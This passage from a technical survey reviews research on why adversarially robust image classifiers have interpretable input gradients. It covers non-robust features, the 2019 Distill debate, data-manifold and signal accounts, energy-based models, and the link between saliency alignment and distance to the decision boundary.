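where $g$ is the output of that layer. The new image $x_r$ got the label of $x$. Since the starting image had nothing to do with this label, whatever remained of it was useless for prediction, and mostly the features used by the robust network were left. This gave the "robust dataset". Repeating the procedure with a standard network gave the "non-robust dataset", whose images tended to look like the random starting image and therefore seemed to have the wrong labels.

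Ilyas and colleagues then trained new networks on each and tested them on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set.

| Training data and method | Clean accuracy | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, standard training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust dataset, standard training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust dataset, standard training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

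The third row matters most because this network never saw an adversarial example during training. Filtering the data gave it a good deal of robustness, though far less than adversarial training gives. Part of the gap comes from the difference between filtered and ordinary images. At a budget of 0.25, a network trained on the robust dataset scored 62% on filtered test images but 48% on ordinary ones.

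Another experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough on their own for classification. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image within an L2 budget of 0.5 until a standard network assigned it to a target class, then relabelled it as that class. The target was random in one version and the next class in the list in the other, so that every cat was labelled "deer". To a person, the resulting training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

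Networks trained on these images nevertheless classified unmodified test images far better than chance. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy was 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% with next-class targets. On Restricted ImageNet, it was 87.9% and 64.4%. The next-class version is the harder test, because a network that learned from what people can see in the training images would label a test photo of a cat as a deer. Ilyas and colleagues found that the next-class network's predictions matched such shifted labels on only 16.2% of test images. When they made the perturbations with a robust network instead, the predictions matched the true labels on 5.8% of test images and the shifted labels on 65.5%.

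The perturbations came from following a standard network's input gradient. They look like noise, but they contain enough information about the classes for a different network to learn from them and recognise new photographs. So a noisy gradient can accurately describe what the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that explanation methods that force a standard network's map to look sensible hide features the network depends on. Ross and Doshi-Velez had raised a similar worry about smoothing.

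The theory also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would pick up similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images. Some architectures learned more from these images than others, and the original network's adversarial examples fooled ordinarily trained versions of those architectures more often.

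### The 2019 debate

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on this work, along with a reply by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) argued that the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes its correlation with the label, but an attack that pushes each image towards its new label restores a little of it, and a network could learn from that. Goh estimated that robust features could explain at least 23.5% out of an accuracy of 88% in the random-target version. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that this can happen, but replied that they had designed the next-class version to rule it out. In that version, the robust features still strongly indicate the original class, so relying on them would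 lower test accuracy. This reply seems right insofar as the next-class result of 43.7% is the figure to trust and the random-target result of 63.3% is somewhat inflated.

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) also objected to the definition of these features. Adding a useful robust feature to a useless fragile one gives a sum that counts as useful and non-robust, although the fragile part has no information about the label. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that the formal definition allows this, but argued that the experiments exclude it, since an attack would flip only the useless part and a network trained on the result would learn nothing that works on real test images.

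*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that other adversarial examples come from flaws in a particular classifier and don't reflect the data distribution. Nakkiran built perturbations that do not transfer to other networks, and networks trained on these perturbations did not learn to classify ordinary images. He also constructed a dataset on which standard networks become vulnerable only if there is label noise or overfitting. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, and said they had claimed that fixing such flaws would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples, not that all adversarial examples come from features.

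In a comment, Eric Wallace suggested that the new network in the relabelling experiment was instead copying the old one through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the result holds across architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights. They added that if it copies the features, those features must be useful on new photographs, which is what they had set out to show. The two sides seem to disagree mostly about what to call this process.

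### Later tests

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised classification. They built robust and non-robust datasets by the same recipe and trained networks on them with three methods that don't use labels: contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion. They then used a linear classifier to measure how useful the learned representations were, as a fraction of what the same method achieved on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the worst fraction was 0.79 for the robust dataset and 0.31 for the non-robust one. On Tiny-ImageNet, the non-robust dataset gave 0.65 with supervised training and 0.14 with diffusion.

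Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. Ilyas and colleagues had called these features useful, meaning that they help predict labels on new images, and Li and colleagues' results do not contradict that. The results do undermine the stronger idea that non-robust features are general properties of photographs that any good learner would find, but the weaker claim is enough to explain a classifier's input gradient.

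The robust dataset has fared worse. Li and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks than PGD, and got about 19% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, close to the original 21.9%. Under an L-infinity budget of 4/255 they got 12%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found 2.0% at 8/255, against 61.6% for adversarial training. This test is much harsher than the original, because a perturbation of 8/255 can have an L2 length of 1.74. Still, if robust features alone were enough for robustness, the gap with adversarial training should be smaller. Crawford and colleagues attribute the gap to non-robust features that remain in the filtered images, while Li and colleagues think part of the vulnerability comes from the model.

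Crawford and colleagues also tried to measure how many adversarial examples exploit features and how many exploit flaws in one network. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights. If a perturbation greatly changes the average output of the other four, it has probably altered a real feature of the data. If their output hardly changes, Crawford and colleagues call the perturbation an "adversarial bug".

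To check the idea, they applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training to the perturbed images. Ordinary PGD examples, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, kept their wrong label 95% of the time. Examples built not to transfer kept it only 4% of the time, and 86% went back to the correct label. On standard networks, many successful attacks at very small budgets were bugs, while larger attacks mostly altered features. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks resisted bugs at small budgets, and attacks needed a budget of about 32/255 to alter features substantially.

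Robust training seems to make the network rely less on fragile features and also to remove blind spots peculiar to that network. The toy model covers only the first effect. The noise in a standard network's gradient could likewise be a mixture of real but faint class information and accidents of one training run, and nothing here shows how much of each it contains. The method also assumes that networks with different starting weights learn the same features, which Crawford and colleagues admit will not hold for every architecture and dataset.

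*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the distinction between robust and non-robust features to medical scans. On images of organs, a robust network's saliency map was more anatomically meaningful than a non-robust network's and changed less under attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival cause of adversarial examples, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap.

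### Why should the remaining features look right?

Dropping fragile features explains why the noise in the input gradients goes away, but not why what remains looks like the outline of a dog. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people also ignore small pixel changes. That isn't enough to explain the outline, because many classifiers that ignore such changes would make no sense to a person.

Suppose every dog photo in a training set came from one faulty camera that added the same strong speckle to each picture. The speckle would predict the label and survive any small perturbation, so it would count as a robust feature. An adversarially trained network could rely on it, and its input gradient would then look like static.

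Ilyas and colleagues got part of the way to an answer with another solvable model. Two classes have normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The best classifier is linear, with a gradient proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so it gives extra weight to directions in which the data vary little. Training against L2 perturbations leaves the learned mean unchanged but replaces $\Sigma$ with

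$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. The added identity term makes the directions more equal.

For example, let the mean be (1, 0.1) and the variances 1 and 0.01. The standard gradient is (1, 10), which points 79 degrees away from the line between the two means. For the robust gradient, the angle is 35 degrees when $\lambda = 10$ (a typical perturbation size of about 0.29) and 12 degrees when $\lambda = 2$ (a size of about 0.75). Moving along the robust gradient takes an input more directly towards the other class. In more than two dimensions, the theorem guarantees an improvement only in the worst case, not for every pair of means.

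In this model, robust training removes the fragile part and also gives the gradient a meaningful direction. That direction is meaningful because it joins the averages of the two classes, but the average of a class of photographs is a blur. Nothing in the mathematics refers to edges, shapes or people. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that making networks both robust and interpretable will require building human priors into training explicitly. Explaining the pictures without such priors also requires the fact that, in photographs, the patterns strong enough to survive a perturbation are mostly ones that people recognise.

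## Do robust gradients follow the structure of natural images?

Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, and choosing every pixel at random almost always produces static. Researchers commonly assume that natural images lie near a set with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, called the data manifold. Srinivas and colleagues used this geometry to explain why a robust network's gradient looks like part of an image. In their account, robust training mostly removes the network's sensitivity to changes that lead away from the manifold, leaving it sensitive mainly to changes along the manifold.

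### Directions along the manifold and away from it

Close to any image, a smooth manifold is nearly flat, just as the Earth's surface looks flat around a single town. The directions within this flat patch are the tangent directions. Small steps along them lead to other plausible images, such as the same face in slightly warmer light. Steps in the orthogonal directions lead off the manifold, as when you add speckle to a photo.

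Let $P_x$ be the projection onto the tangent directions at an image $x$, and $P_x^\perp = I - P_x$ the projection onto the orthogonal ones. Any change $u$ to the image is the sum of a tangent part $P_x u$ and an orthogonal part $P_x^\perp u$. The gradient $g = \nabla_x f(x)$ of a network output $f$, such as the probability of one class, splits the same way.

A network has off-manifold robustness if the orthogonal part of random noise accounts for little of the change in its output:

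$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+P_x^\perp u)-f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\right]} \le \rho$$

It has on-manifold gradient alignment if little of the gradient's squared length is orthogonal to the manifold:

$$\frac{\|P_x^\perp g\|^2}{\|g\|^2} \le \rho$$

If $\rho = 0$, the gradient lies entirely within the tangent directions. If the manifold of CIFAR-10 images had 128 dimensions, a gradient in a random direction would have a $\rho$ of about 0.96, because 2,944 of the 3,072 directions would be orthogonal to the manifold.

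Srinivas and colleagues proved that the two properties are equivalent, with the same $\rho$, for Gaussian noise as its standard deviation $\sigma$ shrinks to zero. For small noise $u$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives $f(x+u) - f(x) \approx g \cdot u$, and the average square of this change is $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$. If only the orthogonal part of the noise is added, the change is approximately $g \cdot P_x^\perp u$, and its average square is $\sigma^2\|P_x^\perp g\|^2$. Dividing this by the first average cancels $\sigma^2$ and leaves the second definition.

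For larger noise, the equivalence needs extra assumptions because the manifold may curve, so a straight step away from one part can land on another. Both definitions are also relative. Multiplying $f$ by 100 makes it 100 times more sensitive to everything but leaves both ratios unchanged, so the theorem doesn't imply that a network with aligned gradients resists attacks.

A small example shows what the orthogonal part does. Let the data lie on a line in the plane, with one class at $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the other at $(-0.8, -0.6)$. A linear classifier $f(x) = w \cdot x$ predicts the class from the sign of $f$, and its gradient is $w$. Write the weights as

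$$w = a\,(0.8, 0.6) + b\,(-0.6, 0.8)$$

where $a$ is the part along the line and $b$ the part perpendicular to it. On the line, $b$ has no effect at all, so the training data can't determine it.

With $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, the gradient is $(-1, 3)$ and $\rho$ is 0.9. An attacker starting from $(0.8, 0.6)$ only has to move a distance of 0.32 to reach the decision boundary at $(0.9, 0.3)$, which is off the line and looks nothing like the other class. With $b = 0$, the classifier gives the same outputs on the data, but the gradient is $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $\rho$ is 0. The attacker then has to move a distance of 1 along the line, to the midpoint between the classes.

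### Signal and distractor

A gradient can follow the manifold and still highlight the wrong part of a picture, because changing the grass behind a dog also produces a plausible photo. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divided each image into a signal, which contains information about the class, and a distractor, which doesn't. A binary mask $m(x)$ selects the signal pixels, and the distribution of the pixels outside it must be independent of the label. Of all the masks that meet this condition, they chose the one that selects the fewest pixels.

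They then considered the Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows the true distribution of images in each class and gives the correct probability of every label. This classifier isn't defined away from the manifold, where every class has zero density, so they assumed a slightly noisy version of the data that has some density everywhere. If the classes are equally common, the gradient of its log-probability for class $i$ is

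$$\nabla_x \log p(i \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid i) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\,\nabla_x \log p(x \mid j)$$

Each gradient on the right is a score, the gradient of the log-density of the data with respect to the input, and points towards more probable images. On the distractor pixels, the score is the same for every class. The sum is a weighted average of these identical scores, so it equals that shared score and the right-hand side is zero. On the signal pixels, the scores differ between classes, so the right-hand side is generally nonzero. This is their theorem that the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier lie on the signal manifold. They also hypothesize that gradients are perceptually aligned exactly when they lie on this manifold.

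The signal is defined purely statistically, so it can include things people don't consider part of the object. The hypothesis is easier to accept when the two match. If photos of horses contain more blue sky than photos of zebras, the sky is signal, and a perfect classifier's gradient should respond to it. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that in a dataset with many varied classes, the background may always be informative, in which case there would be no distractor and even the ideal gradient would highlight the whole picture. Ordinary MNIST has no distractor either, because the entire digit matters and the background is blank.

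The proof also assumes that the scores of all the classes are tangent to one shared manifold. If two classes instead lay on parallel lines a small distance apart, the best classifier would use the gap between the lines, and its gradient would be perpendicular to both. So the theorem applies better to classes that blend into each other than to classes separated by a thin gap.

### Why would training act mainly off the manifold?

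Ordinary networks are far from Bayes-optimal, and robustness objectives don't include any information about the data manifold. An L2 budget allows changes of the same size in every direction, and a gradient-norm penalty, which adds the squared length of the input gradient to the loss, penalizes all directions equally. Srinivas and colleagues gave two reasons why this penalty should still act mainly off the manifold.

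One reason is that the network also has to classify the training data. Because the tangent and orthogonal parts of the gradient are perpendicular, their squared lengths add up, and the objective with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L + \lambda\|P_x g\|^2 + \lambda\|P_x^\perp g\|^2\right]$$

A model that separates cats from dogs must change its output somewhere along the manifold between them, so reducing the tangent part of the gradient eventually raises the classification loss $L$. The orthogonal part can shrink with little effect on $L$. If this is right, robustness along the manifold should increase only when accuracy starts to fall.

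The other reason comes from linear models, where the argument is exact. There, the gradient-norm penalty is the same as weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The best weights under weight decay are a weighted sum of the training examples, so if the examples lie in a linear subspace, the weights do too. Weights on inputs uncorrelated with the label also go to zero.

In the two-dimensional example with a squared-error loss and labels of ±1, the objective is $(a-1)^2 + \lambda(a^2 + b^2)$. Starting from $a = 0$ and $b = 3$, gradient descent in continuous time gives the following after 10 units of time:

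| Penalty $\lambda$ | Along the line, $a$ | Perpendicular, $b$ | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.46 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without a penalty, $b$ keeps its starting value. A moderate penalty removes most of $b$ but barely changes $a$. Only a strong penalty also flattens the output along the line.

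Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this step for deep networks. The first argument assumes that training can adjust the two parts of the gradient separately, but every parameter in a real network may affect both. The argument is also exact only when the signal manifold and the data manifold coincide. They think a formal version may be possible under simplifying assumptions about the model.

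This example is in some tension with the idea of non-robust features. Its perpendicular weight is useless, left over from initialization, but Ilyas and colleagues showed that the static in a standard network's perturbations contains enough class information to train a new classifier. The two accounts are compatible if the manifold is only an approximation. Photographs vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so whether a faint pattern counts as on the manifold depends on how many dimensions you allow the manifold to have. A 128-dimensional manifold would leave out most faint patterns, including some that help predict the label, and a network that dropped them would lose some accuracy.

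### Testing the account on trained networks

The main experiment used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with four robustness objectives, each at a range of strengths:

- a gradient-norm penalty;
- a penalty on the squared change in the output when Gaussian noise is added to the image;
- training on noisy images, as in randomized smoothing;
- adversarial training with an L2 budget.

Srinivas and colleagues estimated the manifold by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, in this case 128, and reconstructs the image from them. Small changes to these numbers give 128 tangent directions at each image. The team then added random noise to test images, either within these directions or orthogonal to them, and measured how much the classifier's output probabilities changed.

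With little or no regularisation, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise of the same size. As the robustness term grew stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. Eventually on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy fell steeply with it. The pattern was similar across objectives, and it is what the first argument predicts.

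The two sensitivities can cross while most of the gradient is still orthogonal to the manifold. A gradient in a random direction is equally sensitive to both kinds of noise when the perturbations have the same length, so for small noise the curves cross when $\rho$ falls below about 0.96. The size of the gap after the crossing matters more. The result also depends on the autoencoder, since any real image structure that it can't represent counts as off-manifold.

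A separate measurement asked whether the gradients look like natural image structure. The best comparison would be with the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier, but nobody has one, so Srinivas and colleagues used the score of a diffusion model instead. (Scores can also serve as training targets for a classifier's gradients.) A diffusion model contains a denoiser $D$, which takes a noisy image and estimates the clean one, and this gives the score at noise level $\sigma$ directly:

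$$\nabla_x \log p(x, \sigma) = \frac{D(x,\sigma) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

Before making any comparisons, they set $\sigma$ to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2 for ImageNet reduced to 64×64 pixels, because the scores looked best at these levels. To compare a gradient with the score, they displayed both as images and computed LPIPS, a distance based on the activations of the image classifier AlexNet. LPIPS tends to match human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do.

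On CIFAR-10, for all three objectives in the main comparison, similarity to the score increased with robustness, peaked at an intermediate strength and then declined. Adversarial training on ImageNet at 64×64 pixels produced the same rise and fall. On full-size ImageNet, similarity only increased, but this test used existing robust networks, and no extremely robust ones were trained.

Srinivas and colleagues divide this range into three regimes. Weakly robust networks are accurate, but they are sensitive to off-manifold noise and their gradients look like static. "Bayes-aligned" networks are also accurate, but they respond more to on-manifold changes than to off-manifold ones, and their gradients look most like the score. Excessively robust networks are also insensitive to on-manifold changes, so they lose accuracy and their gradients look less like the score.

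The theorem doesn't predict this last decline. In the two-dimensional example, $\rho$ stays at zero however strong the penalty gets. The decline probably occurs because an excessively robust network ignores some of the changes that distinguish the classes, so its gradient has less structure. The bird-localisation results of Aggarwal and colleagues were best at the smallest training budget, which is also consistent with an optimum at moderate robustness.

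The term "Bayes-aligned" goes beyond what the experiments measured. The formula for the Bayes-optimal gradient subtracts the average score from the score of one class, which removes everything the classes have in common, but the score alone still contains the distractor. The theorem also concerns probabilities, while the comparison used the gradients of logits. A high similarity shows that a gradient has the structure of a natural image, but not that it picks out the pixels that determine the class.

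Srinivas and colleagues tested that second point on modified MNIST images. Each 56×28-pixel image had a digit in one half, randomly the top or bottom, and the letter "A" in the other. The letter was always the same, so it carried no information about the label. They added noise to only the digit or only the letter. A standard ResNet-18 was already more robust to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the relative difference was much larger for an adversarially trained one. This supports the signal account, but a fixed letter in its own half of the image is about the easiest distractor to ignore.

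They advise that a model should be no more robust than the Bayes-optimal classifier. They also point out that current robustness benchmarks don't distinguish between changes along the manifold and changes away from it.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) studies a different manifold, the set of inputs that a network assigns to a given concept. For the image-and-text model CLIP, inputs from the set for "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise to people. The paper attributes adversarial examples to these sets having far too many dimensions, and reports that the sets have fewer dimensions in more robust networks. This agrees with the two-dimensional example, in which a robust classifier no longer responds to an unnecessary direction.

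### Reading a classifier as an energy function

Another line of work gives a more direct reason to compare a classifier's gradient with a score. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that the logits of any classifier can define a probability distribution over images as well as labels:

$$p(x, y) = \frac{\exp(z_y(x))}{Z}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{\sum_y \exp(z_y(x))}{Z}$$

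Here $Z$ is a constant that makes the total probability one. Nobody can compute it for a deep network, but it disappears when you differentiate with respect to $x$. An energy is a number that is low for probable inputs and high for improbable ones, and in this model the energy of an image is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_y \exp(z_y(x))$$

Dividing $p(x,y)$ by $p(x)$ gives the ordinary softmax, so the classifier's predictions don't change. The log-density of images within a class, $\log p(x \mid y)$, equals $z_y(x)$ plus a constant. On this reading, the input gradient of the class score $z_y(x)$ is the score in the diffusion-model sense, and following it leads towards more typical images of the class.

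Standard training gives no reason for this density to resemble the real one, because adding the same function of $x$ to every logit changes $p(x)$ without changing any prediction. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore trained the density explicitly, and called the result a joint energy-based model, or JEM. Their training starts from a random or previously generated image and moves it downhill in energy, with a little noise at each step:

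$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \frac{\alpha}{2}\nabla_x E(x_t) + \text{noise}$$

The update then raises the energy of the generated images and lowers that of real ones, while the usual cross-entropy loss trains the predictions. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary classifier, and its samples had an Inception Score of 8.76 and an FID of 38.4.

Grathwohl and colleagues noticed that this procedure resembles adversarial training. Both use the input gradient to find images that produce the wrong response, then change the weights to correct it. They also noted that penalising the gradients of a network's outputs around the data resembles score matching, a way of training a model to estimate the score. If these parallels are close enough, adversarial training might shape the density as a side effect. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the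 Generative Ability* (2022) develops this idea into a probabilistic framework that covers adversarial training with and without labels.

Robust gradients follow the structure of natural images imperfectly. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) plotted the energy around natural images and found that a robust classifier's low-energy region was not centred on the image. When the training attacks raised the energy directly, the natural image ended up at the lowest point, with a flatter region around it. Ordinary adversarial training therefore seems to produce a rough version of the density of natural images, which is consistent with the recognisable but flawed pictures these classifiers generate.

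Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, compared the energies of clean, adversarial and generated CIFAR-10 images. An attack changed an image's energy by 10.18 on average in a standard network, 5.93 in JEM and 1.46 in an adversarially trained network. Accuracy under PGD rose in the same order, from 0.06% to 7.28% to 55.08%. But the energies of generated images overlapped more with those of real photographs in JEM than in the adversarially trained network, so robustness and this overlap do not always go together.

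Their own method combines three training terms. One classifies adversarial images correctly, another reduces the energy difference between clean and adversarial images, and the last trains the density of clean images as JEM does. Removing terms shows what each contributes:

| Training terms | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust classification only | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.5 |
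| With the adversarial energy term | 89.84% | 64.69% | 42.6 |
| With the density term as well | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.7 |

Robust accuracy hardly changes between the rows, while sample quality improves greatly. The comparison is imperfect because the training run in the first row collapsed at epoch 41. Even so, a network's robustness doesn't determine how well its gradients generate images.

The sampler's starting images can matter just as much. In the same comparison, the earlier energy-based method WEAT had an FID of 30.7 or 177.9 with the same trained network, depending on how the sampler chose those images. This adds to the suspicion that the seeds account for part of Santurkar and colleagues' results.

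### Is there an optimum in the middle?

Jiang and colleagues offer little evidence for or against an intermediate optimum, because they didn't measure gradient alignment or vary the strength of robustness. Their best model had 66.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and an FID of 27.4, while the best image generator among the JEM variants had an FID of 17.4 but only 29.6% robust accuracy. They see this as an inherent trade-off, in which adversarial training moves some probability away from real images. These results are consistent with image quality declining at high robustness, but comparing two differently trained models isn't enough to locate a peak.

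Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues did look for a peak, but along a different range, in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (May 2026). They trained 11 JEMs with the same architecture and varied only the training objective, from just predicting labels ($\alpha = 0$) to just modelling the density of images ($\alpha = 1$). They compared the networks with people on six benchmarks, including judgements of gloss, the spread of human labels on ambiguous CIFAR-10 images and the tendency to recognise objects by shape instead of texture. The best $\alpha$ was between about 0.3 and 0.8 on every benchmark.

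ClickMe is the benchmark most relevant to gradients. For it, people marked the parts of ImageNet photos they found most informative. Saliency maps matched these markings best at $\alpha = 0.3$. The maps were diffuse and fragmented at $\alpha = 0$, and lost their focus on the object at high $\alpha$. The CIFAR-10 experiments showed a similar rise and fall. But the ImageNet networks worked on a compressed version of each image, and the maps passed back through a separate decoder to reach the pixels, so they aren't plain input gradients of a classifier.

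Some of the peaks are also less surprising than they look, because a purely generative network never learns the labels and so will do badly on any test that needs a classification. Shape bias, for example, kept increasing with $\alpha$, but Chang Ortega and colleagues treated the score at $\alpha = 1$ as unreliable because that network's classification output was untrained. Their results support mixing objectives to match human vision, but they don't directly show how much robustness is best. The evidence on that is still mainly the LPIPS curves on CIFAR-10 and small ImageNet images.

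Even at the best level of robustness, a gradient that follows the manifold may not follow it in the direction a person would choose. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. They searched the inputs of BigGAN for pictures that two of the classifiers assigned to different classes. Searching through a generator keeps the pictures closer to natural images than changing pixels freely would. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for a total of 1,008 pictures.

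The four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make each of them disagree with another model. Because the two classifiers in a pair always disagree, exactly one of them matches each choice, and the average has to be about 50%. The narrow range shows only that none of the four matched people clearly better than the others. The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. These classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

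Reznik and colleagues also mention earlier tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, in which people usually agreed with a robust model when it disagreed with a standard one. Robust training therefore seems to bring classifiers closer to human judgement, but not to match it fully. The geometric account is consistent with the remaining difference, because on CIFAR-10 even a gradient with $\rho = 0$ could be any combination of 128 tangent directions.

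## How can the training objective itself make gradients sparse and image-like?

Two other mathematical accounts start from the decision boundary and the loss instead of the data manifold. One explains why a robust network's gradient might resemble the input image, and the other why training against L-infinity attacks might produce gradients with a few large entries and many tiny ones.

### When does a gradient resemble its image?

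Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, defined the robustness of a classifier at an image $x$ as the L2 distance from $x$ to the nearest input that gets a different prediction. They compared this distance with a quantity they call alignment:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}$$

Here $f$ is the score of the predicted class. The inner product multiplies each pixel by its gradient entry and sums the products. Dividing by the norm makes alignment depend on the gradient's direction but not its size. Alignment reaches its maximum, $\|x\|_2$, when the gradient is a scaled copy of the image or of its negative.

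For a linear classifier that predicts the class from the sign of $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the alignment $\alpha(x)$ equals the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary. The gradient is $w$ everywhere, so $\alpha(x) = |w \cdot x|/\|w\|_2$. The shortest path to the boundary runs parallel to $w$, and moving a distance $t$ along it changes the output by $t\|w\|_2$, so the output reaches zero after a distance of $|w \cdot x|/\|w\|_2$.

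Suppose a linear classifier's boundary passes through the origin and an image has two pixels, $x = (3, 4)$. With weights $(0, 1)$, the boundary is 4 away from the image. With weights $(3, 4)$, it is 5 away, the largest distance possible. With weights $(4, -3)$, the boundary passes through the image, and both distance and alignment are zero. The only way to make such a classifier more robust at this image is to turn its gradient towards the image or its negative.

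The equality fails if the boundary doesn't pass through the origin. The classifier $f(x) = x_2 - 3$ has the gradient $(0, 1)$ and an alignment of 4 at the same image, but its boundary is only 1 away.

Something similar holds for deep networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. Without bias terms (the constants added in each layer), doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, and it follows that $x \cdot \nabla f(x) = f(x)$. With several classes, the function that matters is $h$, the score of the predicted class minus the score of its closest rival. Bias terms add a remainder $\beta$:

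$$h(x) = x \cdot \nabla h(x) + \beta(x)$$

Dividing by the gradient's norm turns the left-hand side into an estimate of the distance to the boundary, based on treating the network as linear around $x$:

$$\frac{h(x)}{\|\nabla h(x)\|_2} \le \frac{|x \cdot \nabla h(x)|}{\|\nabla h(x)\|_2} + \frac{|\beta(x)|}{\|\nabla h(x)\|_2}$$

If the last term is small, an image can be far from the network's decision boundary only when the gradient aligns well with the image, but a large term lets that distance grow without any improvement in alignment.

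### Did the relation hold for trained networks?

Etmann and colleagues tested this on networks trained with a gradient-norm penalty rather than adversarial training. They trained 16 networks on MNIST with penalty strengths from 10 to 180,000, and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with strengths from $10^4$ to $10^7$. They attacked 1,000 validation images per network with three methods that search for a small L2 perturbation.

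On ImageNet, networks with a larger median distance to the boundary also had a larger median alignment. On MNIST, alignment rose at first, then levelled off at a median distance of about 2.4. Around that distance, the inner product went from making up nearly all of the score difference $h$ to less than half, with the bias terms making up the rest.

The two datasets differed more when images were compared within one network. Distance and alignment were highly correlated on MNIST, but not visibly correlated in any of the networks on ImageNet. The linear approximation of the distance closely tracked the distances found by the strongest attack on both datasets, so it doesn't explain the lack of correlation on ImageNet.

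On ImageNet, the median inner product was close to zero before taking the absolute value, so the gradient pointed away from the image about as often as towards it. This weakens the result, because the rise in median alignment means that the values spread out in both directions. In a network without bias terms, the inner product would equal the predicted class's score, which is usually positive, so these networks did not closely match the idealised case.

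The penalty does seem to have brought them closer to it. As robustness increased on ImageNet, the alignment term's share of the upper bound above rose from under 0.55 to almost 0.85. Etmann and colleagues conjecture that the penalty makes the networks more linear. They made networks robust in only one way, so the experiments can't separate the effect of robustness from the penalty's other effects.

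Alignment is also an imperfect measure of what people find meaningful. Black pixels have a value of zero, so they add nothing to the inner product, even where the gradient marks an informative blank area, such as the gap that makes a digit a 3 and not an 8. The measure also changes if the same picture is stored with pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. A gradient that reproduced an entire photo of a dog, including the grass behind it, would get the highest possible alignment.

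Etmann and colleagues suggested that one could train for alignment directly, with a penalty proportional to

$$\|x\|_2^2\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2 - (x \cdot \nabla f(x))^2$$

This is zero only when the gradient is zero or parallel to the image. They warned that the first term also shrinks the gradient, so any gain in robustness might come from the smaller gradient and not from the alignment.

### Why an L1 penalty favours sparse gradients

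Training against L-infinity attacks leads to a different prediction, because the damage from a small attack is proportional to the gradient's L1 norm. Two gradients with the same L2 norm can have very different L1 norms:

| Gradient | L2 norm | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 2 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the evenly spread gradient would have an L1 norm of about 55, compared with 1 for the concentrated one.

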